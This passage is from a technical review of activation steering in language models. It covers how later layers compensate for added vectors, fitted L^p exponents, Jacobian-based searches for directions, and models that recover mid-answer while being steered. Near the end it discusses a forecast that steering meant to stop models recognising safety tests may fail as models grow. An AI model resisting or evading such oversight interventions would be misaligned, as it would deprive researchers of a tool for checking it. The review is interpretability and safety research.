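4. Repeat for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

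They model the response to a push v as

response = F(w₁|f₁ · v|^p + w₂|f₂ · v|^p + …)

where each f is a feature direction of length one, w is the model's sensitivity to it, and F turns the sum into a response. The exponent p determines how a mixture compares with its ingredients.

Suppose two directions are at right angles and equally sensitive. A pure push of length 1 has components (1, 0), and an equal mixture of the same length has components (0.707, 0.707). The L^p norm, which is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers, is 1 for the pure push. For the mixture it is

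(2 × 0.707^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p − 1/2)

| p | L^p norm of the equal mixture | Extra length it needs to match a pure push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 0.96 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| No upper limit | 0.71 | 41% |

At p = 2, only the total length matters, so neither direction is special. As p grows, the model comes closer to having a separate threshold for each direction, which is how the rounding networks of Hänni and colleagues behave.

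Unequal sensitivities show why error correction needs p above 2. With weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the weaker feature alone gives a sum of 1. At p = 2, the equal mixture gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so a direction that represents nothing gets a bigger response than a real feature. At p = 4, the mixture gives (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, less than either feature alone. The sum at p = 2 is also a quadratic form, which has no more independent directions than the stream has dimensions, so it can't favour every feature under superposition, when features outnumber dimensions.

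### The fitted exponents

The pair of wealth and gender gave an exponent of 2.40. The table shows the results for all pairs in Gemma 2 9B, with the 95% confidence interval for each mean.

| Type of direction | Mean p | Interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts (pure) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
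| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The directions in the fourth and fifth rows follow the natural variation of activations, yet their exponents are close to 2. Natural variation therefore can't explain the higher exponents, which answers the objection to the 2024 experiments. The evidence is strongest for pure directions and weakest for directions found by search, where the interval barely excludes 2.

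Pure directions also had exponents above 2 in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of the response, the average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. As they tilted the pure directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

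No one knows a language model's true features, so they also tested a small artificial network whose features they did know. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two of several thousand features are on. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. In one example, a push had to reach a length of 4.1 to 4.3 to take effect along a feature, 4.70 along an equal mixture of two features and 5.93 along a random direction. The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8.

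The pure directions in language models may therefore be imperfect copies of features with higher exponents. But the measurements would fit equally well if the true exponents were about 2.3. The artificial network also differs from a language model in several ways, including having only two layers.

At p = 2.3, a mixture of two directions needs only 5% more length than a pure one. The difference grows as more features are mixed. An equal mixture of n features has a norm of n^(1/p − 1/2), which is 0.74 for 100 features, so that mixture would need 35% more length. This assumes that the formula holds for 100 features, but the experiments mixed only two.

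A single pair can also have an exponent above 2 without any threshold if the effects of its two directions partly cancel. In a linear model, a cosine of −0.09 between the two resulting shifts is enough to give an exponent of 2.3. Over hundreds of pairs, this cancellation should average out unless the effects of pure directions tend to oppose each other. Measuring mixtures with one direction reversed would test for that tendency, because the reversal would turn cancellation into reinforcement.

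A direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature either. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### What competing explanations predict

A direction could have an unusually large effect for at least four reasons, and they lead to different predictions. The table assumes that the two directions in a mixture are equally sensitive.

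| Explanation | Length an equal mixture needs | Response as the push grows |
|---|---|---|
| It matches a feature that error correction lets through | More than a pure push | Small, then a jump |
| Later weights read it strongly | The same | Proportional |
| It crosses a boundary between stable regions | Depends on the boundary's shape | Small, then a jump |
| Nothing downstream opposes it | The same, if opposition is proportional | Proportional |

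The L^p test counts against purely linear versions of the second and fourth explanations. If later layers respond linearly, a push v moves the final stream by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of those layers combined. The squared length of Jv is a quadratic form in v, which corresponds to p = 2, whether J is large along v because later weights amplify v or because no counterweight reduces it.

But the test is designed to leave out how strongly the model responds to each direction on its own, and those responses differ by much more than the 5% advantage of pure directions over mixtures. In one set of measurements, the strongest response was about 70 times the weakest. Linear reading could still explain most of that range.

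Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, give evidence that a model's response to a push varies enormously with the push's direction. For each of three models, they multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together and calculated the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training produces much of this concentration. On average, only about 4% of a random vector's length lies in any given seven of 4,096 dimensions, which may be why random pushes do so little.

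Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result as only about seven directions surviving from end to end, but a low effective rank doesn't require the others to shrink. If a network multiplied seven directions by 1,000 and left the remaining 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would also be about seven, though no layer would have cancelled anything. Jacobians also describe only very small pushes. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, larger pushes, as strong as typical autoencoder latents, visibly changed the output for 40 to 72% of random directions, depending on the layer. None of the random directions reproduced the effects of the latents that bring out the model's assistant persona.

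A layer can be sensitive to small perturbations without being easy to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares three properties of a layer: how well the logit lens can read a concept there, how much better a nonlinear probe does, and how strongly later layers amplify small random perturbations. Logit lens readability is the main predictor of whether steering succeeds. In Gemma 2 2B, a nonlinear probe could identify one family of concepts with over 90% accuracy by layer 5, but the logit lens could not read it at all until layer 18. A concept can therefore be present many layers before it is in a form the output weights can use directly.

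The L^p test doesn't distinguish the effect of a feature from the effect of a boundary. A direction built from French and English prompts may match a feature for French, but it also points towards the activations of French texts, which may lie in another basin. The direction's effect should depend heavily on the starting activation if the boundary matters, and should be similar from most starting points if the feature matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the same directions on 30 unrelated texts. In their wealth and gender example, each pure direction moved the stream more than the random baseline did on at least 63% of the texts at every angle, so the advantage holds for most of the starting activations tested, but not all.

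These experiments also do not distinguish a direction that later weights read strongly from one that they do not counteract. Telling them apart would require adding pure and random vectors of equal length, then measuring how much each later layer writes along or against them. Patrawala and colleagues made a similar measurement for what the model itself had written, and found both reversal and reinforcement. One could also freeze the components that write against a random vector and test whether its effect then rises to match that of a pure vector.

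### Searching for high-impact directions

If important directions have unusually large effects, researchers can look for them without first choosing a concept. MELBO, a 2024 method, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. It needs no labelled prompts. The table of exponents lists MELBO's directions as "found by searching for large effects".

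Mack and Turner (2024), in *Deep causal transcoding*, extended the method. They reason that the effects of unimportant directions fade within a few layers, so a direction whose effect persists across ten or more layers is probably one the model uses. They approximate the change at the later layer as

change ≈ α₁ σ(v₁ · θ) u₁ + α₂ σ(v₂ · θ) u₂ + …

Here θ is the added vector, each v is an input direction, u is the change it causes and α sets the size. The function σ can be linear, quadratic or exponential.

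In the linear version, the best directions are the Jacobian's leading singular vectors, the perpendicular directions that produce the largest responses. They match the model's features only if the features are also perpendicular. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6 and produce perpendicular outputs. A push of length 1 along the first feature triggers it at strength 1 and the second at 0.6, for a total response of √(1² + 0.6²) = 1.17. A push of the same length halfway between them triggers both at 0.89, for a total of 1.26. A linear search therefore returns the halfway direction, which matches neither feature. If each feature responded only when triggered at a strength above 0.95, the push along the first feature would still trigger that feature, but the halfway push would trigger neither.

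In Mack and Turner's experiments, the linear version did worst and the exponential one best, which is consistent with this argument. *Power Steering* (2026) nevertheless returned to the linear approach because it takes little compute. The method starts with random vectors and repeatedly multiplies them by the Jacobian and its transpose, which strengthens the most sensitive directions. This takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers and never requires the full matrix. For one prompt, running it on all the pairs in Qwen3 8B took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

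Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared this method with MELBO on seven behavioural evaluations of Qwen3 14B. The two methods scored similarly on logits, and MELBO did modestly better on the text the model wrote. MELBO's nonlinear search therefore seems to have a smaller advantage here than in Mack and Turner's experiments, but the models and tests were different.

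Other researchers use Jacobians to interpret a direction or to construct one. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), takes the Jacobian from a given layer to the last layer, averages it over many prompts, and multiplies the average by the unembedding matrix. This gives one direction for each token, associated with the model's tendency to say that token (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, 2026). Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens accounts for the later layers' average linear response. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Jacobian for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate" and uses it to steer the continuation of an unrelated prompt towards the bridge.

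A large effect on activations or probabilities doesn't guarantee a meaningful change in behaviour. *Power Steering* reports that some vectors with a large effect on the next-token probabilities changed only the formatting, or produced one nonsensical token before an otherwise normal answer. The direction to which the later layer was most sensitive was also not always the most useful. In Qwen3 1.7B Base, a vector ranked lower for sensitivity raised accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 6% to 90% by making the model work step by step. On those problems, the unsteered model's MLP output already had 3.7 times as large a component along this vector as along a random direction. Along the top-ranked vector, the component was only a third as large as along a random direction, so the model hardly used that direction for the task.

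## What compensation does to steering

Even a direction that the model reads strongly passes through the later layers before it affects an answer. If those layers cancel a fixed share of every added vector, steering has a weaker effect of the same kind, and a larger α restores its size. If the share varies with the direction, the strength or the prompt, the layers can also change the kind of effect steering has, and a larger α may not help.

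Suppose a steering vector for formality also makes answers a little longer, and later layers cancel 80% of its effect on formality but none of its effect on length. Restoring the formality requires adding the vector at five times the strength, which also makes the lengthening five times as large. Someone who saw only the steered answers might conclude that the vector represents length. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer removes some parts of what the previous layer added and reinforces others. This makes such distortion plausible, though they did not test steering vectors.

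### Flat, then steep

A dose-response curve plots a behaviour against the steering strength α. If later layers compensate for small steering changes, the curve should stay flat until the change is too large for them to offset, then rise steeply. But converting logits into probabilities produces a similar shape even when later layers don't compensate.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour 2% of the time, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence) are about −4. Suppose also that each unit of steering strength that the later layers don't cancel adds 1 to the log-odds. The table gives the probability of the behaviour under three assumptions about the later layers.

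| Strength α | No compensation | Half of every push cancelled | First 4 units absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | 88% | 27% | 12% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% | 50% |

All three curves start low and then climb. The last two columns agree at a strength of 8, so a single measurement there couldn't distinguish weakening from a threshold. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities would distinguish them, because the first two cases give straight lines and the third stays flat before it rises.

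Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering shifts a concept's log-odds in proportion to the steering strength, and that examples in the prompt add to the same total. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether it would make statements typical of that persona. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas.

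This makes a large threshold unlikely in that experiment. Proportional cancellation is still possible, because the researchers fitted the slope to the data, and cancellation would only have made the slope smaller. A small threshold is also possible, because a short flat stretch near zero would barely change a correlation between probabilities.

Other measured curves don't show clear absorption either. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model at layer 16 and measured how far its autoencoder activations were from those on a reference dataset. At each of five layers from 16 to 31, the distance followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as steering strength changed, and the best strength stayed in a similar range. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for critical personas to reduce sycophancy. On Gemma, the effect was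 distinguishable from that of random vectors once the coefficient reached 1,000, and it was greatest at 2,000. Variation among the random vectors could have hidden a weaker effect at lower strengths, so this result isn't evidence of a threshold.

These are averages, like the dose curves that Ahmad and colleagues measured, so they could hide a sharp threshold that falls at a different strength for each prompt. Detecting absorption would require measuring log-odds for individual prompts at closely spaced strengths.

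Strong steering degrades answers whether or not anything compensates for it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that as the coefficient increased, expression of the steered trait rose, peaked at low to moderate values, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Normalization is one reason. As α grows, αv dominates the residual stream, and Norm(h + αv) approaches Norm(v) whatever the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the resulting limit for a transformer's next-token probabilities.

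The units used to measure steering strength can also mislead. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used the same coefficients at every layer and multiplied them by the length of that layer's activations. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 and made the output incoherent. Someone who didn't know these lengths might have concluded that the features at layer 24 could not steer the model.

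*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) gives the clearest example of how testing steering at a single strength can mislead. Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusal, both in ordinary chat and as agents using tools, and measured the full curve of effect against strength in each setting. In Qwen2.5 7B, a vector that induces refusal had ten times as much effect on the agent as in chat at one strength, and 0.84 times as much at another. In all five curves that Pinto could score this way, steering seemed stronger in agents than in chat at some strengths and weaker at others.

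Using the model as an agent rather than in chat mainly changed how strong the vector had to be. As an agent, Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum response at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more strength than in chat. Differences in attenuation are probably not the main cause, because in Pinto's earlier measurements on three model families, the vector's level at the final layer in the agent setting was 0.83 to 1.16 times its level in chat.

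Even a full curve can be misleading if it extends into incoherent output. When Pinto steered OLMo 2 7B, running as an agent, towards refusal, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the text had broken down. The standard fit placed the halfway point beyond the maximum, which suggested that the agent needed far stronger steering than the chat model, although the raw data suggested that it needed weaker steering.

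### Aiming for a basin

Finlayson and colleagues think steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. On this account, a push that is too weak leaves the activation in its original basin, and one that is too strong overshoots the target. The best strength would therefore differ from token to token.

Finlayson and colleagues first tried this with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests as the steering vector. Instead of adding the vector at every token, as researchers usually do, they added it once, at greater strength, at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" This moved the activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens also entered the refusal basin without further steering.

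Later layers evidently did not undo that push, but its lasting effect may have little to do with basins. Once the model has written the opening of a refusal, those words are part of its input and make it likely to continue refusing. Giving the unsteered model the same opening would show how strongly the words alone lead it to refuse. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, replacing one token's activation had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next step. The two results are compatible if the effect of a single push lasts mainly through the words it changes.

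The second experiment measured the benefit of choosing the strength separately for each token. Finlayson and colleagues computed a vector from English to Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1, as the difference between the average activations on Wikipedia articles in the two languages. They compared four ways of setting its strength:

- Untuned steering adds the difference as it is.
- Tuned steering uses one strength for every token, chosen on 1,000 tokens from the English Wikipedia.
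- Adaptive steering moves each activation to the point in the neighbouring basin where the expansion speed is lowest.
- An oracle tries different strengths on each test token and keeps the one that best suppresses non-Chinese output, which gives an upper limit.

The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or non-Chinese on 10,000 new Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens of other web text. The remaining predictions, such as punctuation, fall into neither category.

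| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other text | Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

On Wikipedia, the kind of text used for tuning, the adaptive method improved on tuned steering by only 0.6 points on one measure and 1.0 on the other, closing about 9% of the gap to the oracle. On other text, it improved by 1.6 and 3.1 points, closing about 40% of the gap. These gains are statistically significant, but ordinary tuning had already provided most of the improvement over the untuned vector.

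The result fits the idea that a fixed strength overshoots on some tokens and undershoots on others. It is weaker evidence that basins are the reason, because the adaptive method was the only practical one that could vary its strength between tokens. A simpler rule might do as well, such as moving every activation until it is as far along the vector as the average Chinese activation. The test also scored one token at a time, so it doesn't show whether longer passages improve.

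### How much steering is lost

No study gives a general figure for the share of a steering vector's effect that later layers remove. Such a figure may not exist, because results differ so much between vectors. Hahami and colleagues saw the projection onto an injected vector decay, but the disturbance grew for the learned vectors in *One Model, Many Minds*.

The formula for self-repair doesn't provide a figure either, because it starts from a direct effect, and a steering vector may have almost none. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this in a supplementary experiment on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A vector added at an early layer produced 54% of a reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The same vector added after the last layer produced −3% and 6%, neither reliably different from zero. The later layers therefore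 created nearly all of the effect. They may also have cancelled part of the vector, but subtracting one effect from the other can't show how much.

### One write or many

The main experiment in that study compared changing an activation once with changing it at every later layer. The researchers gave the models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In the "shuffled" version of the prompt, the answers were paired with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers then tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token:

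1. In the sustained patch, they replaced it with the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every layer after it.
2. In the single patch, they made the replacement at the chosen layer only.
3. In the steering condition, they added a vector once, at the chosen layer. The vector came from attention heads that help with the task.
4. In the natural-scale condition, they shrank the steering vector to the length of the difference between the correct and shuffled activations.

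Shih and colleagues measured how much each change raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to that of a wrong answer, using 64 prompts per model. They expressed each effect as a percentage of the sustained patch's effect.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained patch | 100% | 100% |
| Single patch | 1.4% | −1.5% |
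| Steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the prompts. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that later layers erase every modest change, so that a change must be repeated or made enormous to work.

The sustained patch includes the last layer, whose activation alone determines the next token. The patch would therefore reproduce the prediction from the correct prompt, at least for the first token of the answer, even if the replacements at earlier layers had no effect.

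The single patch may also have come too early. The attention heads that supplied the steering vectors are in layers 13 to 18, but the patches were at layers 7 and 8. At those layers the last token may hold little information about the task, and later heads would still collect that information from the shuffled examples, which the patch left in place. The patch could therefore have little effect even without later layers counteracting it.

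A 2024 study found that steering sometimes requires ten times a feature's highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the push may have to exceed what the next layer can correct, but they did not test this. If a layer cancelled a fifth of every vector, steering would need only 25% more strength, so ordinary layer correction can't explain a factor of ten. Correction could explain it if the feature lay mostly in directions that the next layer removes completely, up to some limit.

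Such large vectors can also lead to wrong conclusions about what a direction represents. In Qwen, the past-tense vector produced 54% of the reference effect, but when Shih and colleagues replaced it with a vector of equal length built for a different task, the replacement produced 67%. A random direction produced 18%. In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked. Successful steering in Qwen would therefore have been weak evidence of what the direction represents, unless the researchers had also tried other directions of the same length.

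In another test, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The researchers conclude that the effect still depended on the added vector. But if the layers in between had already cancelled 90% of the vector, subtracting all of it would have left the model steered in the opposite direction at 90% of the original strength, which could also destroy the effect. Subtracting only what remained of the vector would avoid this problem.

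The same study also shows that a single small edit can last. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One part of the state depends on the order of the moves. When they changed the internal representation of that part at layer 12, without changing the written text, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another. Edits in random directions succeeded about 2% of the time. Later layers therefore don't generally undo small changes. However, training had taught this model to use that exact variable, whereas a vector built from average activations may not correspond to a variable the model uses.

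### Steering at several layers

If later layers weaken a steering vector, adding it again at several depths should help. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for its method, which looks for autoencoder latents in different layers that are active together and point in similar directions, averages them into one vector per layer, and adds all of these vectors during the run. According to the paper, this prevents the residual stream from returning to its unsteered path between interventions.

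The paper measures behaviour, such as the toxicity of the output, and perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, but it doesn't measure that path. The strongest evidence for using several layers comes from the comparison below, in which Gemma 2 2B is steered away from toxic text. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, so 1 means no change.

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer: drop in toxicity | CircuitSteer: perplexity | Standard vectors: drop in toxicity | Standard vectors: perplexity |
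|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.97 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.92 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

CircuitSteer's effect grew with each additional layer steered, as one would expect if repeated steering prevented later layers from compensating. But each layer received its own vector at the same coefficient, so the growth could come from the larger total change at four layers alone. The standard vectors, which are differences between average activations, were no more effective when applied at extra layers, probably because steering one layer had already removed nearly all the toxicity.

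Other comparisons don't consistently favour steering at several layers. When Saadatinia and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B away from sycophancy, restricting their method to one layer increased the reduction in sycophancy from 0.128 to 0.193 and lowered relative perplexity from 1.49 to 1.04. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full multi-layer version kept the text within their fluency limits. Their lower limit on relative perplexity is generous, at 0.01. Several of the Llama results are near 0.1, meaning the steered text was about ten times as predictable as normal, which can be a sign of repetition.

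CircuitSteer may be a useful method, since it was the only one of nine with an acceptable setting for every combination of model and task in the main comparison. But its results aren't yet evidence about whether the residual stream recovers from steering. Testing that would require comparing a single steering change with several smaller ones that add up to the same length, and measuring how far the stream is from its unsteered path at each layer.

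### Recovery during an answer

The compensation described so far happens within a forward pass, the computation that produces one token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a recovery that happens over a whole answer. They asked models to explain how to do something, while adding the direction of an unrelated autoencoder latent to the activations at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

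Language models sometimes restart and improve an answer while being steered, which researchers call endogenous steering resistance. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models improved in less than 1% of their steered answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. When Llama 3.3 70B was steered with vectors computed from Wikipedia articles instead of with latents, its improvement rate was similar, at 3.6%.

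These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any answer that drifts back to the topic without comment. They also don't show that model size causes the difference. The models differ in training, and McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter model at 41% of its depth, compared with 48 to 62% for the others. They chose the shallower layer partly because the recoveries were clearer there.

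The researchers adjusted the strength of each steering direction until first attempts averaged 30 points. Restarts were most common slightly below that strength, since weaker steering gave the model little to correct and stronger steering made it repeat itself. Most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. This apparent threshold can arise from text generation alone, without later layers contributing, because a few off-topic words make more of them likely.

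Self-repair acts before the model produces a token, so the disturbance may never show in the text. In steering resistance, the model writes off-topic words, receives them as input for the next tokens, and then returns to the topic while the steering continues. A model without self-repair could still do this, and strong self-repair might leave no off-topic words to correct.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether detecting the problem requires access to the disturbed activations. They took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted its answer in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with roughly half of the steered model's. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to cause a restart,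 and continued steering makes restarts less frequent and less likely to improve the answer.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, because the vector is still pushing it away. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes of recovery. Steered answers written without a provided opening scored 8.7. When the model was given an on-topic opening as long as the text after the real correction, its steered continuation scored 30.4. The text after the real correction scored 54.5, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7.

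The other half could come from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction. Selection may also contribute. By the paper's definition, an episode counts as steering resistance only if the final attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 comes from successful corrections, while the researchers did not select the comparison answers for success. A fairer comparison would restart each episode just after the correction and score new continuations.

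There is some evidence that specific latents inside the model contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 latents that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question or belongs to another. Setting all of them to zero during steering cut the rate of restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce recovery. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 latents reduced recovery by 30 to 45%.

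About half of the 26 latents were more active on text that was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery by a similar amount, so the set isn't a simple detector of off-topic text. Most restarts still occurred after all 26 were removed. An unsteered model also restarts when it reads off-topic text, so these latents may be part of ordinary error correction in writing rather than a mechanism that detects steering.

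Instructions can change the restart rate much more. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the same share of them improved the answer.

### Will steering stop working?

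The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that compensation will defeat steering with single vectors. Its author argues that steering has to be strong enough to prevent the model from recovering but weak enough to leave its abilities intact. If better models can recover from stronger steering, the range of usable strengths will shrink until no strength works. The author is particularly concerned about steering that stops a model from recognizing safety tests, since researchers may come to depend on it.

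The post supports this with a small experiment in which Gemma 3 models of different sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered towards "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the largest models became incoherent before they answered "owl". Two other factual questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same narrowing. As further support for the forecast, McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which steering was less effective in larger Llama 2 models.

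The experiment used five coding questions and one simple way of building vectors. Its goal was also demanding, because it tried to make the model state a particular falsehood rather than change its tone or its willingness to refuse. In the comments, the author suggests that this goal explains much of the difficulty, and that larger models may store facts more redundantly across more layers. Redundancy alone would make a fact hard to override, even if no layer responded to the vector. Another commenter steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method that works through the weights, and saw no clear decline in steering's effectiveness with size.

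Steering still works on larger models in several of the experiments above. Pinto's vectors induced refusal in Gemma 3 12B. Saadatinia and colleagues reduced toxicity in Qwen3.5 27B by 0.12 to 0.21, depending on the strength, even with a standard vector at one layer, and by up to 0.45 with CircuitSteer. Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the most resistance, explicitly recovered in fewer than one in 25 steered answers. Compensation within a forward pass also does not always increase with size. Among the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, larger ones repaired a smaller share of the damage.

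The forecast is therefore more convincing for well-known facts than for steering in general. For long answers, it also depends on how often models restart, and the effect of a one-sentence instruction suggests that rate could change quickly even if later layers treat an added vector the same way. A better test would steer models of several sizes from one family towards the same behaviours, scale the steering strengths to the length of each model's residual stream vectors, and record the log-odds of the behaviour and the coherence of the text at each strength.
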